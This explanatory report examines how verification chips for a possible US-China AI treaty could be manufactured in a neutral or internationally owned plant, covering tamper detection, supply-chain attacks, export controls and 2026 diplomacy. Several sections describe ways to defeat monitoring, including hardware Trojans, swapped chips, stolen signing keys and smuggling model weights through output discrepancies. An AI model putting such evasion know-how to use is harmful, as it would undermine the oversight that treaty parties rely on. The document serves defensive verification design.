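# Making AI Treaty Verification Chips in a Neutral Country or an Internationally Owned Plant

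## Verification chips and the tests of a neutral plant

A verification chip records or checks what AI hardware does, so that another state can confirm that the hardware's owner is keeping an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each might have to rely on readings from chips inside the other's data centres, and each would want assurance that the other had not tampered with those chips during manufacture. They could make the chips in a third country that both accept, or in a plant that belongs to an international organization. No such treaty or plant exists, but there are candidate host countries, export rules that would bind them, and several older institutions that a founder might copy.

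### What an agreement might limit

The prover is the state or company that has to show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both. Checking matters because a state that holds back on AI while its rival does not may fall behind, so neither is likely to hold back on trust alone.

The simplest rule would cap the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Another would make developers test a model before wide release, for instance to see whether it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only rules on very large projects, those that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. They argue that most such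 rules require a verifier to find out which models, data and code actually ran on the hardware.

The verifier has to confirm that the prover's declared computing was what the prover claimed, and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. Verification chips help to check declared computing and to detect undeclared computing in known data centres, but they cannot reveal a building where nobody installed them. Baker and colleagues therefore combine hardware with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Three of their six layers of verification depend on people rather than devices. If a chip were corrupted, the verifier would lose its most detailed evidence but would still have other sources.

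### Two kinds of verification chip

A guarantee processor is a small computer through which all data and instructions enter and leave an AI chip. It can encrypt them and keep a record of the chip's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory together in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Processors in many enclosures pool their records and issue a joint statement, for example that a certain model took fewer than a set number of operations to train. The verifier learns nothing else about the model. Each processor signs its statements with a private key, which is a secret number stored inside it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the key so that the processor can no longer sign statements. A stricter version would also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic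 fuses on it.

A network tap works from further away, copying the intermediate results that chips constantly exchange while training a large model. The prover declares what it ran, and a small computing cluster guarded by both sides checks the copied traffic against that declaration. Operators could fit some versions to existing data centres. The analysis is the weak point. Baker and colleagues say it is still an open research problem how to establish from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. They expect determined states to be able to get round all the hardware methods until much more research is done.

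What a neutral plant must be able to make depends on whether the verification chip is a separate part. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare building the guarantee processor into the AI chip with adding it afterwards. Building it in gives better protection, but it needs the AI chip manufacturer's cooperation, and they estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work. An add-on is quicker, but easier to detach and more exposed to interference in the supply chain. It would also allow a wider choice of host, because a much more modest plant could make a separate chip, while a plant making built-in processors would have to make the AI chips too, which only a handful of factories in the world can do.

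Petrie and colleagues observe that the natural solution would be a trusted inspector, but that the major powers have no inspector whom they would all trust with such access. Their device is a substitute for the inspector. But someone has to manufacture it, and they accept that every party would need to be satisfied with the security and monitoring of its supply chain. Publishing the design, as they recommend, lets both rivals study what the chip should be, but doesn't let them confirm that the factory built it that way.

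### How a chip is made, and where a change could enter

Engineers first describe a chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a set of drawings that shows where every transistor and wire goes. Most teams license some ready-made blocks from other firms, and they depend on design software from a few suppliers.

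A mask maker then transfers the layout to masks, glass plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. These go to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The fab coats a wafer with light-sensitive material, shines light through a mask, etches the exposed pattern, adds or removes material, and implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. It repeats this cycle layer by layer, in several hundred steps over weeks or months. Each generation of the technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres, though the number no longer matches any one measurement on the chip. Nodes of 28 nanometres and older count as mature, and many more countries have fabs for these than for the newest ones.

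A finished wafer holds hundreds or thousands of identical chips. Machines touch each chip with fine probes to find the faulty ones, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant mounts each good chip on a base with electrical contacts, seals it and tests it again. Different companies in different countries often make the masks, process the wafers and package the chips. A neutral fab that sent its wafers abroad for packaging would solve only part of the problem.

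A hardware Trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip's circuit. A designer could plant one, or it could arrive inside a licensed circuit block. Someone at the mask shop could alter the layout file. In the fab, an engineer could change the implanted atoms in a few transistors, leaving the wiring as designed. A worker in packaging could swap one chip for another that looks the same. If the plant loads a verification chip's private keys, someone who copies them can forge the chip's reports even when the chip itself is genuine.

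Testing chips after they are made is a poor defence, because a Trojan can stay inactive until it receives a particular signal. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying a billion every second would take almost 600 years. To examine the circuit directly, inspectors have to strip the chip layer by layer under a microscope, which destroys it, so they can't check the chips that go into service this way.

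Sampling detects some kinds of tampering better than others. A change in the masks appears on every chip made from them, so one chip is enough if inspectors can recognise the change. Swapped chips may be few, so a sample can miss them. Suppose the plant delivers 10,000 chips and the verifier dismantles 300 at random. If 100 chips have been swapped, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 5 percent; if 10 have been swapped, it is about 74 percent. Inspectors must also be able to recognise a false chip, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a finished chip's layout against the original design description as an open problem.

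### Integrity and continuity

Both rivals need integrity and continuity from the plant. Integrity means the chips it ships match the agreed design and contain nothing else. Continuity means no outside state can stop it from producing.

When a supplier withholds a spare part and a production line stops, everyone knows within days, and usually knows who did it. The parties can complain, negotiate or draw on stocks. A corrupted chip, however, may never be discovered. The verifier will keep believing its reports, and if the corruption does come to light, every earlier report from that batch becomes doubtful too. A stockpile gives some protection against a halt in production but none against corruption, since the stockpiled chips may also be corrupt.

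So a host can do well on one test and badly on the other. A country might open its plant to inspectors from both sides but run it on machines that only American or allied firms can service. Its chips could be trusted, but the US government could stop it from making them. A country with its own tools and materials could keep producing chips, but if its security service worked closely with one of the rivals, the other would have reason to suspect tampering.

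A continuous supply of verification chips matters because AI hardware ages quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Each new generation would need new verification chips. If a treaty allowed no AI chip to run without one, a state that could halt the plant could delay its rival's next data centres, and the rival would have an excuse to build them unmonitored. In the scheme of Petrie and colleagues, a guarantee processor could also block its AI chip unless it received a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Control of the updates would then matter as much as control of the production line.

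### The five tests

Five questions cover the ways in which a plant could lose one or the other.

| Test | Question | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who can give the plant orders? | Integrity and continuity |
| Covert access | Can either rival's intelligence service reach its staff or machines? | Integrity |
| Cut-off | Can either rival withhold tools, parts, software or materials? | Continuity |
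| Inspection | Does the host's law let both rivals look inside? | Integrity |
| Endurance | Would the arrangement survive a crisis between them? | Integrity and continuity |

Ownership here includes control that doesn't appear on the share register. A government that holds no shares may still be able to replace managers, block a sale or requisition output, and a parent company abroad may answer to a government that has no formal role in the plant. Covert access requires no orders from the owner. An intelligence service needs the help of only one process engineer, or one technician from the firm that maintains the machines, and the owner may not know about it.

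The cut-off test has to be applied to each input separately, because a fab that can replace nine of its ten suppliers still stops without the tenth. The inspection test is partly legal, since trade-secret law, security clearances and export rules can all keep a foreign engineer off a production floor, and showing someone how a process works can itself count as exporting technology. A host fails the inspection test if it admits American inspectors but turns away Chinese ones.

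Opening a plant to inspection also makes covert access easier, because each rival chooses its own inspectors and their work gives them a reason to study the machines. A plant closed to both sides would be harder to infiltrate, but neither side would have much reason to trust its chips. No host can fully allow inspection and fully prevent covert access, so the practical question is whether the plant's operators can monitor the inspectors as closely as they monitor the plant.

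Endurance is the hardest of the five tests to judge in advance, because it depends on whether the plant would still pass the other four when relations worsen. It is easy to agree on inspection, supply and keeping spies away while relations are good. But the plant would take years to build and then have to serve successive generations of AI chips, so it would outlast the leaders who approved it.

### US-China talks as of December 2026

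No signed or announced agreement between the United States and China calls for verification chips. The two governments have only a channel for discussing AI and some statements of principle.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington meeting they agreed to set up a way to communicate about AI incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump also said at the time that the United States was ahead and that "I'm not looking to open it up." A treaty that put Chinese-approved monitoring devices in American data centres would require the United States to open up considerably.

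The incident channel was not yet working by mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. Reuters also reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to look for ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. New friction arose the same week, when the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, its coalition on AI and chip supply chains, signed a declaration on protecting those chains, and the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

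Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence, which says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans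 in charge of military AI*.

Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no content, timetable or method of application, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement is still a change of tone from a president who had resisted regulating AI, and it could lead to rules that would need checking. The measures described so far would make little use of verification chips. An incident hotline needs no chips, and a promise to keep humans in military decisions concerns command procedures, which a record of data-centre traffic would hardly capture. Petrie and colleagues also think it would be very difficult to ensure that a monitoring chip stays in a weapon once a conflict begins. Chips would be much better suited to checking a limit on training, but neither government has announced such a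 limit.

Much of the present calm between the United States and China depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has two years left in office. The trade truce between the countries runs only to 10 January 2027, and the two men were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

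## Proposals for trusted chips, with and without a shared plant

A plant that makes verification chips does not have to be in a neutral country if both rivals can monitor it closely enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international body that would agree on a standard design for the guarantee processor and then oversee production through its own staff, representatives of member states, or both. These measures could apply to a plant anywhere, even in one of the rival countries, if the government let the overseers in.

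### Oversight inside the plant

The overseers would lock manufacturing machines to the agreed design, so that a machine could make something else only after a representative of the international body authorised it. The lock would have to cover both the masks and the recipes of doses, temperatures and times that machines follow to etch, deposit and implant material. Changing a recipe can alter a chip even when its masks are perfect.

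The plant would have security cameras, strict access controls, and a representative of each major bloc on site at all times. Background checks on employees would look for links to intelligence agencies. Someone other than the manufacturer would run automated tests on every finished chip. The overseers would choose at random which testing site received the chips from each production line, so a spy who had corrupted one site couldn't count on the altered chips arriving there. They would also assign finished devices to customers at random, to stop a state that had slipped a bad batch through the plant from buying it up.

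Aarne and Petrie would publish these procedures and reward outsiders, including intelligence agencies, for defeating them in authorised tests. They point out that secrecy would help little because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway. They expect that even an imperfect version would make production harder to compromise than other stages of a device's life. They base this judgement on how many layers of protection an attacker would have to get through, and no fab has yet operated under the joint watch of two rival states.

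The host government can still expel foreign staff, requisition the building or put pressure on an employee's family, and the overseers can report this but not prevent it. In an American plant, Chinese representatives would be watching people who live under American law, and the reverse would be true in a Chinese plant. A neutral host would have the same powers but less reason to use them.

### How much a sample can catch

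As a last check, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a small random sample of finished devices, for instance one in a thousand. Testers would feed these devices unexpected inputs, confirm that tampering sets off the self-disabling circuit, and image some of the chips in detail.

Suppose an attacker has altered *n* chips and inspectors sample a share *p* of all the chips. Each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of picking at least one altered chip is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 63 percent with 1,000 altered chips and about 10 percent with 100. A footnote in Aarne and Petrie mistakenly gives this formula as the chance of picking none, but they correctly interpret the 63 percent as the chance of catching the attacker.

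If inspectors recognise only a fraction *q* of the altered chips they examine, *p* times *q* takes the place of *p* in the formula.

| Altered chips | Inspectors recognise all | Inspectors recognise half | Inspectors recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the chance of detection is independent for each chip, as when dust spoils one image but not the next. An attacker would more likely make the same change to every altered chip, and a method that can't detect the change on one will miss it on all of them. If there is a 50 percent chance that the method can detect that kind of change at all, the chance of detecting an attack that alters 1,000 chips is half of 63 percent, or about 32 percent. Imaging every chip the plant makes would raise it only to 50 percent.

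How many chips an attacker must alter depends on the kind of cheating. Aarne and Petrie estimate that hiding a forbidden training run would take a large number, breaking rules on the use of a model would take a few, and copying a powerful model out of the monitored system might take only one. Sampling one chip in a thousand therefore gives some protection against secret training but almost none against model theft. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip, inspectors would have to sample about 3 percent of output if 100 chips were altered, and about 26 percent if 10 were. Detailed imaging destroys the chip, so at the higher rate the plant would lose about a quarter of its output.

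Whether a 63 percent chance of exposure is good enough depends on what a state would lose if caught. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that monitoring hardware should aim to reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspection does, because no hardware can be made tamper-proof against a determined state. A government that valued the treaty might be deterred by a 63 percent chance, but it would have much less to fear from a 10 percent chance.

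### What imaging can recognise

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes an experiment in which Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany measured how often imaging finds a change to a chip. They used chips made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre process nodes. Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed the chips and had them manufactured for his doctorate, so the researchers had both the design files and the finished chips. Because they couldn't insert a Trojan into a finished chip, Moos altered the design files instead, and the others searched for mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

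The searchers ground and etched the chips down and took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers. Software compared these images with the altered files, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a ready-made group of transistors that performs one logical operation. The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, few enough to check by hand.

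Three years later, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They tested a new method, which compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell, on the 24 changes (six at each node) in which one standard cell had replaced another.

| Process node | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
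|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every change, but at 65 nanometres it also produced thousands of false alarms because bright specks in the images looked like connections. The test was small, with six changes per node, and Moos had not picked them to be hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues also found that every node had some cells that looked the same, or nearly the same, in the images but had different functions, and that the 28-nanometre node had the most such cells.

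They attribute the similarity mainly to the cells themselves, so sharper images may not remove it. Designers can do more by identifying the look-alike cells and leaving them out of the chip, with little effect on its area or speed. This would suit a verification chip well, because the two rivals would agree on the design before production began. Matching a scan to a design, which Baker and colleagues called an open problem in 2025, now looks close to solved for this kind of change at mature nodes.

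The Bochum work covers only an attacker who swaps standard cells after an honest team has finished the design. A single employee with access to the files could do that. If the plant's managers were part of the plot, they could change the silicon in ways that don't show in such images, and Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of production. Imaging therefore protects well against a spy in an honest plant but poorly against a dishonest plant. This is the best technical argument for caring about who owns the plant and where it is.

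Inspectors inside the plant could also use its own measurements. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), describes building a three-dimensional picture of a chip from measurements taken during production and comparing it with one built from the design file. This check need not destroy the chip, so it could cover many more chips than a sample would. But the fab would have to hand over process data that commercial foundries guard closely, and the inspectors would have to trust its instruments. A plant built for verification could give inspectors access to that data from the start.

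All this favours older process nodes, where imaging works best. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a separate monitoring processor needs far less performance than the AI chip beside it, so an older node might be good enough. Yet a guarantee processor has to handle everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, and Ansari finds no published estimate of how much that would slow the AI chip down. Until engineers build one, nobody can say whether a guarantee processor made on a node old enough to inspect well would be fast enough.

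### A neutral inspector instead of a neutral plant

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique protects it sufficiently. In its summary of the survey, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that a software update can't repair a chip that someone has corrupted during design, manufacture or packaging.

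Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for chips whose corruption would do the most harm. Verification chips would clearly be in that group. They also propose that neutral third-party authorities carry out the checks, and suggest data-sharing methods that would let companies prove what they made without revealing trade secrets.

Under this plan the inspector is neutral and the plant can be an existing commercial foundry, which would save the expense of building a new one. The plan would do little to ensure a continuous supply, because an inspector can certify that a foundry is making trustworthy chips but can't make it keep producing them after a government orders it to stop. Both rivals would also have to trust the same inspector, and Aarne and Petrie expect that governments would have to create an international body for this work.

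### Paired chips

Rivals who can't share a plant could each make their own chip and check one against the other. In Aarne and Petrie's version, everything passes through two guarantee processors built to the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. The device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor is useless unless the other has it too, and other countries can trust the pair as long as they believe the two blocs aren't colluding. The arrangement works best with only two blocs, which fits a treaty between the United States and China. Aarne and Petrie think it would be bearable for the cost to rise from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's price.

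A component still has to compare the two processors' outputs, and anyone who could tamper with it could defeat both processors. Aarne and Petrie would protect this component with an enclosure that both sides trust, or with several nested enclosures made by different blocs. They also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be as hard to open as possible. They reject the same exchange for the processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's AI chips.

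Pairing improves integrity but makes supply and operation easier to disrupt. Every device needs a processor from each bloc, so either bloc could halt new installations by withholding its own. A bloc could also make devices lock by building a fault into its processor. A neutral plant could reduce both dangers by making the comparing part under joint supervision and holding the right to manufacture either processor if one bloc stopped delivering.

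An older proposal, *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016), pairs a fast, untrusted chip with a slow, trusted one. The fast chip produces a mathematical proof that it computed correctly, and the trusted chip checks the proof. This avoids having to make the fast chip in a trusted plant, which can be orders of magnitude worse in price or performance than an advanced commercial plant. The trusted chip still has to come from a trusted plant, though a modest one might do. A correct result also doesn't show that the fast chip kept its secrets, since it could give the right answer and still leak a private key.

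### Monitoring without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues try to remove the need for a shared chip. They place a gateway on every data link between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to send the matching data to a guarded facility, which repeats the computations and checks them against the prover's declaration. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record.

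A prover could try to smuggle results out in details that the hashes don't cover, such as spare fields in the data packets or the timing of the packets. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites those fields and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need random numbers, and whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them. So each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

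Each side checks the other's equipment with optical splitters, simple parts that copy the light in a fibre. The prover can see everything that reaches the verifier and confirm that it consists only of correct hashes, while the verifier can check that the prover's equipment hasn't altered the hashes. Neither has to trust a processor the other supplied, so both could use parts from their own factories.

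The gateway still needs a test in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. By comparison, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the lead time for adding secure processors and enclosures to existing chips at one to three years. The gateway works only if the data have no other way out, so inspectors have to watch the building for hidden cables and transmitters. Even then, it can only make the results of a forbidden computation hard to take out of the cluster, not stop the computation itself.

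The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's own answers. Repeated runs of a model can differ slightly, so the checkers have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a prover could use that tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token (a word or part of a word). In a cluster of 200,000 AI chips at full capacity, this adds up to about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent progress in making the computations exactly repeatable, which would close most of this leak.

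A treaty that relied on such gateways could begin without a neutral plant. Cankaya and colleagues regard a transparent supply chain as useful extra protection, but their design doesn't depend on one. However, a gateway stays with the building, so it can't track an AI chip that someone moves elsewhere. It also can't stop a chip from running. If the treaty required either, each AI chip would need a guarantee processor, and the rivals would again have to agree on who made it.

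The guarded facility might also need trusted processors, because it handles the prover's secrets and gives the verifier its answers. Cankaya and colleagues think it could use untrusted hardware if network taps controlled everything that went in and out. If that failed, a neutral plant could supply the trusted processors, and it would have to make far fewer than if every AI chip in the world needed one.

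## Export controls, tools and materials

A neutral plant would need machines, software and materials from several countries, and the governments of those countries could stop it by blocking exports. US export rules reach furthest because they can apply to goods that have never been in the United States, if American parts, software or machines went into making them. China announced similar rules in October 2025 but has suspended them for now. For the cut-off test, a plant's location therefore matters less than where its equipment comes from.

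### How American rules reach a foreign plant

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. A supplier has to work out whether American rules cover an item, and then whether the buyer, the country or the intended use requires a licence. American-made goods stay under the rules wherever they go, so a plant in Malaysia might need the bureau's permission to resell a used American etching machine to a Chinese company.

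US export rules can cover a foreign-made item because of its American content. The supplier adds up the value of the American parts and software in the item that would themselves need a licence for the buyer's country, then divides the total by the item's price. The rules apply if this share is above 25 percent for most countries, or above 10 percent for a few embargoed ones. Where the 25 percent threshold applies, a Japanese machine that sells for $10 million isn't covered if it contains $2 million of such parts, but is covered if it contains $3 million. For some advanced chipmaking equipment there is no minimum share, so any amount of such content brings it under the rules.

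The foreign direct product rule applies to an item based on how it was made, regardless of what it contains. The United States can claim control over a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the equipment essential to making it was itself such a product. A chip from a Taiwanese fab may have no American parts, but American machines probably etched and inspected it. Almost every fab has some American equipment, so the second condition could cover nearly all chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has limited it by writing several versions of the rule, each for particular buyers, countries or uses.

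The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed party goods covered by American rules needs a licence, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The requirement can cover ordinary goods that other buyers in the same country can get without a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules without consulting the public, and those rules would not stop it from listing a neutral plant.

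The rules also cover knowledge. If someone in the United States shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, American law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Letting a visitor look closely at a machine can be enough. The same principle applies to American technology abroad, so a German engineer in a German fab might need an American licence to teach a Chinese colleague to run an American inspection machine. Sharing such technology with a Chinese treaty inspector might also require a licence.

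A licence is needed only for technology that the United States controls for China, and much of the know-how for 28-nanometre chips is not controlled. Published information is also exempt, so if the rivals published the verification chip's design, as Petrie and colleagues recommend, they could discuss it freely with anyone. The difficulty would be in sharing how the machines work and the recipes they follow, which overseers would have to understand to notice an unauthorised change.

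### Huawei and TSMC in 2020

In May 2019 the bureau put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. American companies then needed licences to supply it. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that made Huawei's most advanced chips, continued to make them because it judged that they had too little American content to come under the rules.

On 15 May 2020 the bureau closed this gap by changing the foreign direct product rule. The new version covered chips that a foreign fab made to Huawei's designs with certain American equipment or software. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that day and had until 14 September to ship chips already in production. Huawei could still have bought standard chips designed by other companies, so in August the bureau extended the rule to those.

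TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, within four months because it could not run its fabs without American machines, parts and software. TSMC was not on any list itself, and the Taiwanese government had not decided to cut Huawei off. Huawei relied partly on stockpiled chips, and did not release a phone with an advanced processor from a Chinese foundry, SMIC, until August 2023.

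The Huawei rule is still in force and applies to chips made on any process node. This would create a problem for a treaty, because much Chinese AI work runs on Ascend processors, which Huawei designs. If a neutral plant used American machines to make 28-nanometre verification chips to go beside Ascend processors, it would need an American licence to deliver them to Huawei. The treaty would have to commit the United States to an exemption, and China would want to know how easily a later president could withdraw it. The bureau made both changes in 2020 without a vote in Congress.

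### A 28-nanometre line, part by part

This table lists the main inputs that a new plant outside the United States and China would need to make verification chips at 28 nanometres, and the governments with the most direct power over those inputs.

| Input | Main suppliers | Governments | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan, United States | In development |
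| Etching machines | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | United States, Japan | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Naura, Piotech |
| Inspection machines | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | United States, Japan | Weak |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Empyrean, for part of the work |
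| Spare parts and servicing | Mostly the makers of the machines | The same as for the machines | Partial |
| Light-sensitive coatings | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan | Limited |
| Industrial gases | Linde, Air Liquide, Nippon Sanso | Several | Yes |
| Gallium | Chinese refiners | China | China is the main source |
| Rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | China is the main source |

The strictest American controls on logic-chip factories start at the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes and mainly target China. A 28-nanometre plant in Europe or Southeast Asia could buy most of its machines today without trouble. It would still be affected by controls on named buyers such as Huawei, controls on particular machines, and China's controls on minerals.

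Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, has the fewest suppliers. The finest layers of a 28-nanometre chip need an immersion machine, which shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water to print smaller details. ASML and Nikon are the only established makers of these machines. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019, and it extended its restrictions to the best immersion machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

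Whether a machine needs a Dutch export licence depends on its model, even if the buyer plans to make only mature chips. The licences apply to exports outside the European Union, so a plant in Singapore would need Dutch permission for some machines that a plant in Germany could buy without it. In 2011, chipmakers were producing 28-nanometre chips in volume on immersion machines older than those the Dutch rules cover. A new plant would have to find these machines second-hand. A plant that worked at 65 or 90 nanometres could avoid immersion machines. Inspectors can also image chips from those nodes, so an older node would help with integrity and continuity if the chips were fast enough.

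The broker Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times article, estimates that local suppliers' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition and much weaker in inspection, where the American company KLA dominates. Weakness in inspection matters more for a verification plant than for an ordinary fab, since overseers would use the plant's own measurements to look for tampering.

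Design software is the easiest input to cut off, because customers need regular licence renewals and updates. In May 2025 the US government told the three main suppliers that they needed permission to sell to China, and it lifted the restriction in early July. The order made no exception for mature chips. If it were cut off, a plant could keep using its installed software, at least until the licence ran out, but might not be able to revise the chip's design.

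Machines also need parts and specialist engineers. Within days of the United States tightening its export rules in October 2022, American toolmakers pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory chipmaker. A fab can run for a while without them, but it makes fewer working chips as its machines drift out of adjustment.

Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on chipmaking gases, and Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive coatings. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of several chip chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. The plant would therefore have to stay on good terms with Japan as well as the United States and China.

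The plant would need little gallium, since an ordinary silicon logic line uses hardly any, though makers of radio and power chips need it in quantity. Inspectors might use a little in instruments that cut through chips with a beam of gallium ions, and they could easily store several years' supply. Rare earths are harder to avoid. Yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching chambers, and machines that position wafers often contain magnets with dysprosium or terbium. Toolmakers buy most of these materials, so a Chinese restriction would probably first affect the plant by delaying spare parts.

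If the plant tried to stay independent by buying half its machines from each rival, either one could stop production by withholding its half, because wafers pass through every kind of machine. The plant might last longer if each rival feared retaliation, but that fear would not deter a rival that wanted the treaty to end. To pass the cut-off test, the plant would need two working sources for each essential tool, but no Chinese immersion lithography machine yet has an established record in commercial production.

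### Congress and allied toolmakers

Congress spent much of 2026 considering how to make allied countries follow American export controls on China. The main bill is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking tools 150 days to match American restrictions, extendable by up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and more delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment.

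Under the Senate version, the department would also normally have refused permission for repairs, software updates and technical help for machines already installed at named Chinese factories. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators have since weakened this part, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission for the work but would not face an outright ban. The bill is not yet law, but in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

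According to Zhang, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports critics' argument that a freeze on maintenance could backfire because Chinese chipmakers might take their machines apart and copy them. If they succeeded, a neutral plant would eventually have a second source of lithography machines.

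The bill targets factories in China, so it wouldn't apply to a plant in a third country. It would still weaken the case for relying on Dutch or Japanese suppliers to guard against American pressure. If the United States can decide whether ASML may repair a Dutch machine in Shanghai, China has reason to doubt that ASML would be free to repair one in a neutral plant during a crisis.

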